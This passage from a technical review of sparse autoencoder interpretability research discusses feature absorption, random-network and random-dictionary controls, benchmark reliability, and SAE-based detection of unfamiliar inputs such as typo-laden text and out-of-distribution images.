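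They report that Tree SAEs match or beat the best existing designs on absorption and splitting, reconstruct better than Top-K SAEs, and find many more coherent parent-child pairs. Tree SAEs performed comparably to Matryoshka SAEs at larger sizes, so their main advantage is an explicit hierarchy of features that researchers can inspect.

When a parent feature in the tree misses an input, all its children miss it too. A feature outside the parent's branch can still absorb the parent, and most of the absorbing features in Gemma weren't special cases of the letter. A tree also allows each feature only one parent, but "tw" would need two. Zhang and colleagues suggest SAEs structured as lattices or general graphs for this reason, though they haven't built one.

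With an SAE that is already trained, an easier repair is to count the concept as present if either the general feature or one of its absorbing features is active. In the example with s, adding the "st" feature would recover 306 of the 682 misses. But 44% of the tokens that activate it don't start with s, so precision would fall, and in a wider SAE the researcher might have to add dozens of such features for a similar gain.

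## Checking that the match is not an artefact

A feature can have a high F1 on held-out data even if the network does not represent the concept, or if it does but the SAE did not find it. The match may come from structure in the text that even an untrained network would pass on, or from the large size of the dictionary. Researchers test for this by running the same procedure on a network or an SAE that cannot have learned the concept.

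### Networks with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained Top-K SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on four altered versions of each:

- a version with random noise in place of every weight, matched to the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix
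- a version that kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that stand for tokens at the input and output, but randomized everything else
- the model as it was before any training
- the trained model with a fresh random vector for each token every time it occurred, so that the input had no consistent meaning

A language model described 100 features per SAE, then used each description to judge whether marked tokens in a text activated the feature. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomized networks overlapped, while the version with inconsistent input scored near chance. Explained variance showed a broadly similar pattern.

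In the smallest models, the trained network had a clearer lead over the random one. Bricken and colleagues had also found that interpretability scores separated trained from random one-layer networks. Another earlier study found much more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones.

The entropy of a feature's activation across tokens did separate the trained networks from the randomized ones. Heap and colleagues took each feature's strongest examples, added up its activation on each vocabulary token, and calculated the entropy of the resulting distribution. A feature that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that divides its activation evenly among eight tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose with depth in the trained networks but stayed low in the randomized ones, whose features mostly responded to one token or a few. High entropy alone doesn't show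 that a feature is abstract, though, because it was also high when the input was noise.

A random network can produce features that are easy to describe because it still gives each token its own vector. More formally, suppose the input is a sparse sum $x = Dz + \text{noise}$, where most entries of $z$ are zero. Multiplying by any matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z + W\,\text{noise},$$

which is a sparse sum of the same entries along new directions. Random layers may also make the data sparser. Heap and colleagues found some evidence for both effects in small networks but don't know which matters more in transformers.

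Which randomised network to compare with depends on the claim. If its embeddings are random too, "cow" and "tiger" start with unrelated vectors, so a feature in the trained network that is active on many animal names is good evidence that the network learned something. If it keeps the trained embeddings, the comparison tests whether the later layers added anything. Heap and colleagues conclude only that average interpretability scores can't show that SAEs find what trained networks learn, not that SAEs miss it.

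### What SAEBench measures

The SAE itself needs a similar control, and most such comparisons use measures from SAEBench. Karvonen and colleagues built this benchmark because better reconstruction at a given L0 did not reliably lead to better results on other tasks. In principle, an SAE of unlimited width could reconstruct everything perfectly with an L0 of 1 by giving every input its own feature, but those features would explain nothing about the inputs.

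| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the network still predicts text when reconstructions replace its activation vectors |
| Automated interpretability | How well a language model predicts a feature's activations from its own description |
| Sparse probing | How accurately the best one, two or five features classify labeled texts |
| Feature absorption | How often other features stand in for a letter's main features |
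| RAVEL | Whether swapping features can change the country the network gives for Paris but not the language |
| Unlearning | Whether forcing some features to negative values removes knowledge of biology but not of other subjects |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing the features for gender stops a biased classifier from using gender to predict profession |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing the features for one class harms that class's classifier more than the others |

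These scores need careful reading. Loss recovered, for instance, is

$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0},$$

where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the network's ordinary prediction loss, $H^*$ is the loss with reconstructions, and $H_0$ is the loss when zeros replace the activation vectors. Zeros do so much damage that a poor reconstruction can still score well. If $H_{\text{orig}}$ is 2 and $H_0$ is 12, an SAE that raises the loss to 3 gets 0.9.

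### Random dictionaries

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compares ordinary SAEs with three variants in which one part stays at or near its random starting values. With a frozen decoder, the decoder directions stay fixed and only the encoder is trained. With a frozen encoder, only the decoder and the activation thresholds are trained. With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions can change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. The table shows averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 features and an L0 of 160, trained on one layer of Gemma-2-2B.

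| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

On automated interpretability, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90. The paper's main result is that the baselines match trained SAEs, but it uses the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline matched them on every measure. In tests across three layers of two language models, the baselines did significantly worse than the trained SAE in all 30 comparisons on reconstruction, 21 on one-feature probing and 20 on RAVEL. With only three seeds, the remaining comparisons don't establish that the scores are equal.

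The "random" baselines can also learn directions that align with concepts. A direction that must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any concept direction perpendicular to that value, which is a very strong alignment in 2,304 dimensions. But this freedom doesn't fully explain the baselines' probing scores. Raising the minimum cosine to 0.95 cuts the possible alignment to 0.31, yet the one-feature probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64.

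The encoder determines which inputs activate a feature, so the frozen encoder is the most relevant baseline for detecting a concept. It had the lowest one-feature probing score, but was only 0.08 below the trained SAE, on a scale where guessing would score 0.50.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, compared a trained Gemma Scope SAE with 16,000 features to an SAE with a random encoder and decoder, setting the random SAE's threshold to match the trained one's L0. The random SAE did worse on all six measures he tested. It scored 0.74 on five-feature probing, compared with 0.86 for the trained SAE, 0.69 on interpretability, compared with 0.79, and 0.29 on RAVEL, compared with 0.70.

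He also kept the trained SAE's encoder but shuffled its decoder directions among the features. The RAVEL score again fell to 0.29, while the probing and interpretability scores hardly changed, because they use only the encoder. A feature can therefore score well on both even if its decoder direction is unrelated to the concept.

"Sanity Checks" presents its results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. Chanin's results show that the scores do respond to training, but he warns that someone could mistake a random SAE's probing score of 0.74 for a weak but meaningful result. The two papers are compatible. A trained SAE's score of 0.74 is unimpressive if a random SAE gets the same, so the margin over the random SAE matters more than the score itself.

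### Data with known concepts

Nobody has a list of the concepts in a real network, so we can't count how many an SAE has missed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, avoid this problem by generating activation vectors from a known list of concepts. Their standard dataset has 16,384 concept directions in 768 dimensions. A few concepts are common, most are rare, and some tend to occur together. 10,880 of the concepts form trees in which a child is present only when its parent is, and never together with a sibling. The SAEs have 4,096 features, deliberately fewer than there are concepts.

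The best design, Matryoshka, reached an average F1 of about 0.88, while linear probes averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common concepts. The SAE's average is over its features, each scored against the concept it fits best, so a concept that no feature matches doesn't lower it. The real shortfall in coverage may therefore be larger than the gap between 0.88 and 0.974.

When a feature misses part of a concept in a real network, the label may be wrong, the concept may not lie along a single direction, or the network may not represent it at all. In the synthetic data, the labels are exact and every concept is a direction, so the miss must come from the SAE or its training.

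Testing against known concepts can also reveal when good reconstruction is misleading. A Matching Pursuit SAE chooses its features one at a time, each time taking the one that best fits what remains of the activation vector. It had the best reconstruction of the designs tested, but poor F1. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the concepts into fewer dimensions, its reconstruction improved while its F1 fell. In a real network, where the true concepts are unknown, the fall in F1 would have been hidden and the SAE would have seemed to improve.

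"Sanity Checks" includes a harder synthetic test, with 3,200 concepts in 100 dimensions and about 20 present at a time. When the concepts varied widely in frequency, four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the concepts, nearly all common ones, while the Top-K SAE recovered 43%. These concepts are probably packed too tightly for the percentages to apply to real networks. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng's lower bound for reading this many properties with dot products is several hundred dimensions, ignoring constants.

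Rankings from SynthSAEBench seem more likely than exact scores to carry over to real networks. The benchmark reproduces several patterns seen in those networks: Matryoshka SAEs have better features despite worse reconstruction, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs perform almost equally well, and a higher L0 raises recall and lowers precision. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had to guess how crowded, correlated and hierarchical real concepts are, and their data contain no manifolds. A design that fails under these favorable conditions is unlikely to succeed on a real network, while success on the benchmark is much weaker evidence about how the design will perform there.

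### Auditing the benchmark

Chanin checked six SAEBench measures using the synthetic data, Gemma-2-2B and other models. He left out absorption because it diagnoses only one fault, and unlearning because it needs chat models. He also included sae-probes, a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 classification tasks instead of five, and cross-validation to choose the probe's settings.

He first ran each measure five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed of the evaluation. If the five scores have a standard deviation of $s$, two SAEs tested once each must differ by about $3.93s$ for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level. This minimum difference is 0.035 for one-feature probing, slightly more than the gap between the fully trained SAE and the frozen decoder in the table. It is only 0.004 for sae-probes, but 0.083 for TPP with 50 features removed, where the average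 score is 0.094.

Next, he followed four SAEs through training on 1.5 billion tokens. When the test removed 50 or more features, both SCR and TPP tended to fall during training. Taken literally, this would mean that training makes SAEs worse.

He then used 35 synthetic SAEs to compare the scores with the known concepts. The table shows the rank correlation between each score and how closely the SAE's decoder directions matched the true directions.

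| Measure | Few features | Many features |
|---|---|---|
| Probing for single concepts (1 or 16) | +0.70 | +0.49 |
| TPP (10 or 500 removed) | −0.03 | +0.60 |
| SCR (10 or 500 removed) | +0.65 | −0.64 |

At the usual setting of 10 features, TPP scores were unrelated to the SAE's quality on concepts the SAE should have learned. SCR looked better at that setting, but it ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

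Chanin recommends avoiding both TPP and SCR, though he doesn't fully explain why they fail. He suspects that TPP responds to concepts mixed together within features. SCR also depends on how its internal classifier is trained. Raising the number of examples per training step from 16 to 64 lowered its correlation with the true directions from 0.79 to 0.54. Another plausible reason is that removing 500 features takes out much more than the target concept.

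This weakens some of the evidence for Matryoshka SAEs, because SCR and TPP were two of the five measures on which they did best in SAEBench. The synthetic results still support their lead. SAEBench is also poor at distinguishing similar designs. When Chanin compared four variants of the Matryoshka SAE, with three training seeds each, only 7 of 34 scores reliably separated them, and four of those seven measured reconstruction.

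Chanin helped build both benchmarks, so the audit comes from an insider. Its comparison with known concepts also depends on the synthetic data. For SCR, the correlation ranged from +0.90 to −0.10 across versions of the dataset, although the extra versions had only five trained SAEs each. The audit couldn't test automated interpretability or RAVEL this way because they need real text or a real language model.

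### Scores that can't detect a wrong name

Even with a good SAE, a faulty score can make a wrong name look right. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate this with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron is active on the dogs and the cat, so its correct name is "pet". (What they call recall is precision as defined earlier, and vice versa. The table uses the earlier definitions and adds F1.)

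| Proposed name | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

If a neuron responds to pets, "animal" can have the same precision as "pet", and "dog" can have the same recall. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng check other scores for this weakness by altering the correct labels in two ways. The missing labels test removes half of the positive labels at random, which imitates a name that is too narrow. The extra labels test labels random inputs as positive until the number of positive labels doubles, which imitates a name that is too broad. A score passes if it falls noticeably for more than 90% of neurons in both tests, on real and simulated neurons.

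Only five of 18 scores clearly passed both tests: F1, correlation, cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve, and intersection over union (the number of inputs in both sets divided by the number in either). Accuracy failed both tests. The difference in average activation, a common way to rank features for a concept, failed the missing labels test. Balanced accuracy and the area under the ROC curve failed the extra labels test. Correlation also failed the extra labels test when half the sample came from the strongest activations.

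Most failures come from rare concepts. Suppose a feature is active on exactly the 10 inputs out of 10,000 that contain a concept, and someone wrongly labels 10 more inputs as containing it. Balanced accuracy falls only from 1 to 0.9995, because the wrong labels are a tiny share of the 9,990 inputs where the feature is inactive. F1 falls from 1 to 0.67.

Heap and colleagues compared trained and random networks using the area under the ROC curve, so a stricter score might have separated the two better. Tests that use newly generated texts can't catch a name that is too narrow, because those texts cover only what the name describes.

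Passing both tests is only a minimum requirement, so Oikarinen and colleagues also used neurons whose function they knew, such as those in a classifier's final layer. They checked how well each score ranked correct names above wrong ones. Correlation did best, averaging 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.81 for F1, probably in part because F1 ignores how strongly a neuron is active.

### Controls for a single feature

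Most published controls compare averages over many features, but a researcher can apply the same ideas to one match. The control has to repeat the whole search, including the choice of feature and threshold, because a random dictionary also gets to offer its best candidate. The following controls each catch a different error:

- Repeat the search with an SAE trained on a randomized copy of the network. A similar F1 means that the match may come from the tokens and not from anything the network learned.
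- Repeat it with a random encoder of the same width and L0. This catches matches that any large dictionary would contain.
- Shuffle the decoder directions and repeat any experiment that edits activations. If the result survives, it doesn't depend on the feature's own direction.
- Run the evaluation with several seeds, which catches differences between SAEs that are only noise.
- Train the same SAE design on synthetic data with known concepts, to catch designs that reconstruct well without finding the concepts.
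- Remove half of the concept's labels at random, then separately double them. A score that barely falls can't detect a name that is too narrow or too broad.

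## Testing on foreign inputs and on a concept left out of training

A feature can pass every control for artefacts and still activate on the wrong inputs when tested on unfamiliar kinds of text or images. The controls use the same kinds as the original search, and training an SAE doesn't determine which inputs of other kinds should activate the feature.

For example, suppose the third entry of every activation vector in the training data is zero, and a feature has encoder weights $(0, 1, 0)$ and a bias of −0.5. Changing the weights to $(0, 1, 5)$ doesn't affect the feature's score on any training input, so the loss stays the same. But the foreign input $(0, 0, 1)$ now has a score of 4.5 instead of −0.5, so it activates the feature.

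Training won't remove such a stray weight. If $b_{\text{pre}}$ is zero, the gradient for a feature's encoder weights is a weighted sum of training inputs, all of which have a third entry of zero, so plain gradient descent leaves the third weight at its random starting value. Real activation vectors vary at least a little in every direction, so training constrains every weight somewhat. But in directions where the data hardly vary, even a badly wrong weight barely raises the training loss.

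### Exclusion, retention and coverage

Zhang and colleagues recommend testing three things separately:

- Exclusion: how few foreign inputs activate the feature or combination.
- Retention: how accurately it still detects the known concept.
- Coverage: how much of a concept absent from the SAE's training data the features can detect.

A feature that never activates passes the first test, and one that always activates passes the third. Retention needs its own test because researchers usually improve exclusion by adding features to a combination or raising a threshold, and either change can also exclude some examples of the known concept.

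Suppose a broad combination has an error of 0.04 on known data and is active on 10% of foreign inputs, while a narrow one has an error of 0.07 on known data and is active on 1% of foreign inputs. Which one has the lower total error depends on how much of the test data is foreign.

| Share of foreign inputs in the test data | Broad combination | Narrow combination |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.040 | 0.070 |
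| 20% | 0.052 | 0.058 |
| 80% | 0.088 | 0.022 |

When more than a quarter of the test data is foreign, the narrow combination has the lower total error, even though its error on known data is nearly twice as high. The total doesn't show this, so a report should give the errors on known and foreign data separately.

### Artificial foreign points

Zhang and colleagues ran such a test with artificial points on three of their datasets. For the overlapping clusters in a plane, they drew foreign points from the gaps between the clusters. Random sampling of this kind would mostly miss the relevant region in the embeddings of Imagenette images and Yelp sentences, which have hundreds of dimensions, so there they built each point as

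$$x = \rho\,(\cos t\;\bar{u} + \sin t\;v).$$

Here $\bar{u}$ is the average direction of the real data, $v$ is a random direction perpendicular to it, $\rho$ is the length of the point and $t$ is its angle to $\bar{u}$. They drew $\rho$ and $t$ from the middle 80% of the values in the real data, so the artificial points resembled real ones in length and angle. They kept a point only if a flat boundary could separate it from all the real data.

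They then chose features using no foreign points, 20% foreign points or 80% foreign points, keeping the total number of points fixed. With 20% foreign points, few foreign points fell inside the chosen concept regions: 1.05% for the overlapping clusters, 2.2% for Imagenette and 0.6% for Yelp.

Retention of known data was worse. For the overlapping clusters, the ReLU SAE's error on known points rose from 0.0235 without foreign points to 0.0274 at 20% and 0.0429 at 80%. On Imagenette, giving foreign points more weight raised the error on real data from 0.041 to 0.066 for ReLU and from 0.019 to 0.049 for Top-K. At moderate weights, the selection mainly excluded foreign points, but at high weights it began to do so at the expense of known ones.

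On Yelp, the error rose only from 0.170 to 0.178, but this is weak evidence that the chosen combinations generalize, because they had little accuracy to lose. Each star rating covers a fifth of the sentences on average, so a feature that is never active has an average error of 0.20, only slightly worse than the combinations. If the combinations were rarely active, they would exclude nearly all inputs, which may also be why Yelp had the fewest foreign points inside its concept regions.

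Better boundaries existed, at least for the overlapping clusters. When 80% of the points were foreign, flat boundaries constructed around each concept had a total error of 0.0033, compared with 0.0089 for the best trained ReLU SAE. Including foreign points in the selection data didn't produce features that fit the known concepts more tightly, because selection can only choose among the boundaries that training produced.

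### Why random points are easy to exclude

Zhang and colleagues warn that their artificial points for Imagenette and Yelp may be easier to exclude than real inputs close to a known concept. High-dimensional geometry supports this. The Imagenette embeddings have 768 dimensions, so the dot product of a random direction with a feature's direction, both of length 1, is typically about $1/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.036$ in size. If the feature requires a dot product of 0.15, fewer than one random direction in 10,000 will activate it, so it can pass such a test even if it fits its concept poorly.

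Requiring that a flat boundary separate each point from the real data adds little, because in so many dimensions even a new photograph of a tench would probably meet this requirement.

Real unfamiliar images give different results. In *Sparsity as a Key*, Oh, Shin and Kim (2026) trained a Top-K SAE on the vector that an image classifier uses to summarize a whole picture. The classifier sorts pictures into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. For each class, they identified the core features, those with the highest average activation on its images. They then chose photographs containing none of the ImageNet classes from iNaturalist, a collection of animal and plant photographs, and gave them to the classifier. On the photographs it labeled as plant pots, the core features for plant pots were clearly active, though more weakly than on real plant pots. The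 core features for rosehips, an unrelated class, were almost inactive. The same pattern appeared across classes and in other image collections.

An unfamiliar photograph tends to activate the features of the known class it most resembles, while a random point would not be expected to. An exclusion test for a tax law feature should therefore include contracts and accounting manuals as well as machine code. If the feature is inactive on machine code but active on half the accounting manuals, the low false-alarm rate on machine code is of little use to someone sorting office documents.

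### Leaving out the tench

Zhang and colleagues tested coverage by comparing SAEs trained on all ten Imagenette classes with SAEs trained on every class except tench. They used labeled tench images to choose the features in both cases. The table gives the best F1 for tench.

| SAE | Trained with tench | Trained without tench |
|---|---|---|
| Top-K | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| ReLU | 0.87 | 0.74 |

A single feature achieved the Top-K score of 0.98, while the score of 0.80 required a combination of features. Training on tench therefore seems to have produced a dedicated feature, but features learned from other classes could partly substitute for it.

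The ReLU combination without tench had a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.61. It would find 610 of 1,000 tench examples and raise about 39 false alarms. Its false-alarm rate is about 0.4%, so its precision would fall to about 12% if only one input in 1,000 showed a tench.

Leaving tench out hardly affected the other nine classes, whose errors changed by between −0.009 and +0.012. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a drop in F1 for one concept, while the others stay about the same, could reveal that the concept was missing from an SAE's training data. But measuring that drop requires a second SAE whose training data included the concept. With only one SAE, a low F1 could equally mean that the concept is hard to separate.

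Tench is a favorable choice for this experiment because it is the easiest of the ten classes to separate from the others. A linear classifier trained to do so misclassified only about one in 100,000 training examples. Coverage could well be lower for chain saws, the hardest class, but Zhang and colleagues left only tench out of training.

Moreover, tench was left out of only the SAE's training data. DINOv3, the model that produced the embeddings, had trained on a far larger collection of images that probably included many fish, so its activation vectors already separated tench from other things. The experiment shows that an SAE's features can be reused for a concept the network already represents, but it doesn't test concepts that are also new to the network.

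It is also unclear what the borrowed features respond to. Photographs of tench in ImageNet often show an angler holding up the fish. Features for hands or outdoor scenes could raise the F1 in this dataset but miss a tench swimming in a pond. A set of underwater photographs would help test for this.

The SAE combinations were inactive on nearly all the artificial points, yet they detected more than half of the tench examples. These results are compatible because photographs of tench share colors, textures and shapes with photographs of other things, whereas the artificial points lie in random directions. Zhang and colleagues also chose features to be inactive on the foreign points in one test and active on tench in the other. Good exclusion of foreign points therefore doesn't predict poor detection of tench.

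### The energy score

All three tests need inputs whose labels or origin the researcher knows. Once a feature is in use, new inputs arrive without labels, and the best one can do is look for signs that an input is unfamiliar. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, combine two such signs in what they call an energy score:

$$F(x) = \frac{\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{s} + \sum_i a_i \log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

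The first term is the reconstruction error divided by $s$, the median error on the SAE's training data. In the second term, $a_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ and $p_i$ is the share of training inputs on which that feature is active. A rarely active feature adds more to the score because its activation is more surprising. With natural logarithms, an activation of 1 adds 6.9 for a feature that is active on one training input in 1,000, but 2.2 for a feature active on one in ten. A feature that is active on half of the training inputs adds nothing.

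Suresh and colleagues intended the two terms to be on a similar scale, but their results suggest they aren't. The first term is about 1 for a typical training input, but typo-free text scored 527.9 on average in their smallest model, so nearly all of that score must come from the second term. The score therefore seems to measure surprising activations and hardly reflects the reconstruction error. The second term also grows when the same features activate more strongly, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that more features are active.

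### Typos as unfamiliar text

Suresh and colleagues trained a small language model because it is hard to find text that is certainly unfamiliar to a large one. They trained the 25-million-parameter model only on TinyStories, a collection of simple GPT-4-written stories that they expected to contain no typos. They then corrupted a growing share of the words in new stories by swapping two letters, replacing a letter with a neighboring one on the keyboard, or changing the capitalization.

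The model processes text one character at a time, and the typos didn't change the number of characters. An ordinary tokenizer might split a misspelled word into more pieces, and the longer sequence alone could activate more features.

The number of different features active in a story rose almost steadily with the share of misspelled words. When every word contained a typo, nearly 30% more features were active than in the original story. SAEs trained from other random seeds gave very similar energy scores, so the warning sign seems more stable than the individual features. The scores also rose for changes in style:

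| Text | Average energy score |
|---|---|
| TinyStories | 527.9 |
| Modern poetry | 558.0 |
| TinyStories with typos in half the words | 568.7 |
| Shakespeare | 600.4 |

Suresh and colleagues call the additional features spurious concepts. That may be right for a model that has never seen a typo, but the experiment counted the active features and didn't test whether they were the wrong ones. A feature for unusual letter pairs, for example, would correctly activate on a misspelled word.

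A repeat of the typo experiment tested Llama 3.1 8B on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Typos in 5% of the words lowered the model's accuracy from 66.7% to 51.0%, and the number of active features rose with the share of words that had typos. On a version of the test designed to exclude questions the model might have memorized, typos in 75% of the words lowered accuracy from 53.7% to 46.3% and activated about 10% more features. Llama uses an ordinary tokenizer, which often splits misspelled words into more tokens, so part of this rise may come from longer sequences. The results also don't show that the additional features caused the wrong answers.

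The energy score worked well as a detector on the small model. The table compares it with two measures that don't need an SAE. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an activation vector is from the average, scaled by how much the data vary in each direction, and entropy measures the model's uncertainty. The figures are areas under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a random text with typos scores higher than a random one without.

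| Measure | Typos in 20% of words | Typos in 80% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

The lead over the Mahalanobis distance is modest, but the two scores were almost uncorrelated at 20% typos, so a researcher might detect more unfamiliar text by using both.

To use the score to flag unfamiliar text, someone has to choose a threshold. Suresh and colleagues tried a threshold two standard deviations above the training average, which correctly classified 97.7% of the clean texts and 99.8% of those with typos in 80% of the words. But the best threshold depends on the kind of unfamiliar text, which the user usually doesn't know in advance.

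Subtler differences were much harder to detect. Suresh and colleagues also tested jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model answer requests it should refuse. A detector that used only the number of additional active features distinguished successful jailbreaks from unsuccessful ones with 68% accuracy, which is better than chance but much too unreliable to act on by itself.

### Detecting unfamiliar images

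For images, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compare the features that are active on an image with those that are usually active on its class. Their method, called SAID, works as follows:

1. Train a Top-K SAE on each of several layers of an image classifier, using ImageNet.
2. For each class and layer, average the feature activations over all training images of the class.
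3. For a new image, take the class that the classifier predicts and compute the cosine between the image's activations and that class's average.
4. Average the cosines over the layers. A low result means that the image is probably unfamiliar.

Karmacharya and colleagues tested SAID on eight sets of images outside ImageNet's classes, using two classifiers, a vision transformer (ViT) and an older convolutional network (ResNet-50). They compared it with seven existing methods that don't use SAEs. The table shows three of these, including the one with the highest AUROC on each network. ViM combines the classifier's scores with the part of the activation vector that lies outside the main directions of the training data. The last two columns give the share of unfamiliar images that a method wrongly accepts when it accepts 95% of the familiar ones.

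| Method | AUROC, ViT | AUROC, ResNet-50 | Let through, ViT | Let through, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAID | 0.924 | 0.896 | 26.4% | 30.5% |
| ViM | 0.893 | 0.893 | 36.0% | 29.3% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.894 | 0.740 | 35.2% | 57.8% |
| Nearest neighbors | 0.874 | 0.872 | 37.1% | 34.1% |

SAID clearly outperforms the other methods on the vision transformer. On ResNet-50, it performs about as well as ViM, slightly better on one measure and slightly worse on the other.

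Most of SAID's lead comes from images that look nothing like those in ImageNet. On handwritten digits, its AUROC on the vision transformer was 0.986, compared with 0.947 for the best other method. On the two collections whose objects most resemble ImageNet classes, it scored 0.726 and 0.873, practically level with the best other method. On ResNet-50, it scored 0.643 on the harder of these two collections, below the best other method's 0.725.

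Some of SAID's lead may come from its use of several layers rather than from the SAEs, since most of the other methods used only the last layer. Karmacharya and colleagues found that adding the earlier layers improved the nearest-neighbor method more than it improved SAID, though SAID still performed better overall.

They also checked whether the names of features still fitted unfamiliar images. A vision-language model named each feature from the training images that activated it most strongly. A language model then judged whether the names of the most active features applied to 200 familiar and 400 unfamiliar images. The names fitted the familiar images more often, and the gap was larger in later layers.

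### Images close to a known class

Images of unknown classes that closely resemble known ones are difficult for SAID and most other detectors. *Don't Replace, Complement* (Shin and Kim, 2026) focuses on these images, which activate the features of the predicted class much as familiar images do. Checking whether those features are active therefore helps little, so Shin and Kim measure whether the activation vector's position along the features' directions is unusual.

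Each class is represented by the 16 features with the highest average activation on its training images. The decoder directions of these features span a 16-dimensional subspace. The test measures the Mahalanobis distance between a new image and the average image of the class within this subspace. The feature activations themselves vary too much from image to image to serve as coordinates. With 32 features active per image, two images of the same class shared only about five on average.

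Shin and Kim added this distance to the scores of 18 existing detectors on seven image classifiers, which improved the detection of similar-looking classes for all 126 detector-classifier pairs. The improvement essentially disappeared when they replaced the 16 directions with random ones or with those of 16 randomly chosen SAE features, which suggests that the choice of directions matters.

In a third control, Shin and Kim used the principal components of each class's own images instead of an SAE. The results were slightly better on two of the three main classifiers and worse on the third, so an SAE is a good way to find directions that describe a class, but not the only one. Even with the added distance, the AUROC for unknown classes that look like known ones was only about 0.8 on the main classifiers, so these classes often go undetected.

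Oh and colleagues use the pattern of activation on a class's core features instead. They divide the activations of these features by their sum, so that they add up to 1, and do the same for the class average. If $P_i$ is the resulting share for feature $i$ on the new image and $Q_i$ is its share in the class average, the score is

$$\sum_i P_i \log \frac{P_i}{Q_i}.$$

If three core features normally have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, an image with the same shares scores 0, and one on which all three are equally active scores 0.24. Unfamiliar images tend to have the flatter pattern. On the vision transformer, the method misclassified 41.0% of the unfamiliar images as familiar, compared with 43.4% for the best alternative tested, though its AUROC was slightly lower. On another classifier, Swin, it did worse than the best alternative on both measures. Doubling every activation doesn't change the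 score, so the score doesn't reflect the other difference that Oh and colleagues found, that core features activate more weakly on unfamiliar images.

### What a count of active features can't tell

Counting active features is much simpler than computing any of these scores, but it doesn't work for Top-K SAEs, where the count is almost always $k$. Suresh and colleagues therefore restricted their experiments to SAEs trained with a penalty on the sum of activations. With a Top-K SAE, a researcher has to look at which features are active and how strongly, as in the image methods.

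Where the number of features can vary, it also depends on how many concepts the input contains. A crowded street scene contains more concepts than a photograph of a clear sky, so an SAE may need more features for it even if both are familiar. A fairer comparison would match the inputs for length and complexity, as the typo experiment did by comparing each story with a corrupted copy.

Other measures of sparsity can move in the opposite direction. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) reports that the final activation vectors of language models become sparser as inputs become less familiar, with activity concentrated in fewer dimensions. This is compatible with the typo experiment because the entries of an activation vector aren't SAE features, so the vector can become sparser while its SAE representation becomes denser. For example, suppose an SAE has the decoder directions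 $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(0.71, -0.71)$. Changing the activation vector from $(1, 1)$ to $(1, 0)$ reduces the number of nonzero entries from two to one, but increases the number of features needed to represent it from one to two.

A count or an energy score also describes the whole input rather than the concept of interest. A customer complaint full of typos may be flagged as unfamiliar, but a good complaint feature should still be active on it. An accounting manual may look familiar and still activate the tax law feature by mistake. Finding missed and mistaken activations requires labeled examples of these kinds of inputs.

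## Testing on new combinations of familiar concepts

An input made up of familiar concepts can still be unfamiliar if those concepts have never appeared together. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) gives the example of "Christmas in July". A Christmas feature should be active on a text about Christmas in July, even if every Christmas text in the SAE's training data was set in winter.

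### The three-concept test

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with a compositional split, which keeps every concept in the training data but leaves out some combinations. In the smallest version, which has three concepts, each training input contains the first and second or the second and third, and each test input contains the first and third. For example, the training texts might mention Christmas with snow, or snow with July (skiing in New Zealand), while the test texts mention Christmas with July.

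Several rules would detect Christmas perfectly in these training texts. In the table, a concept counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent, and a feature is active if its score is above zero.

| Score | Christmas and snow | Snow and July | Christmas and July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christmas − 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Christmas + snow − 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Snow − July − 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

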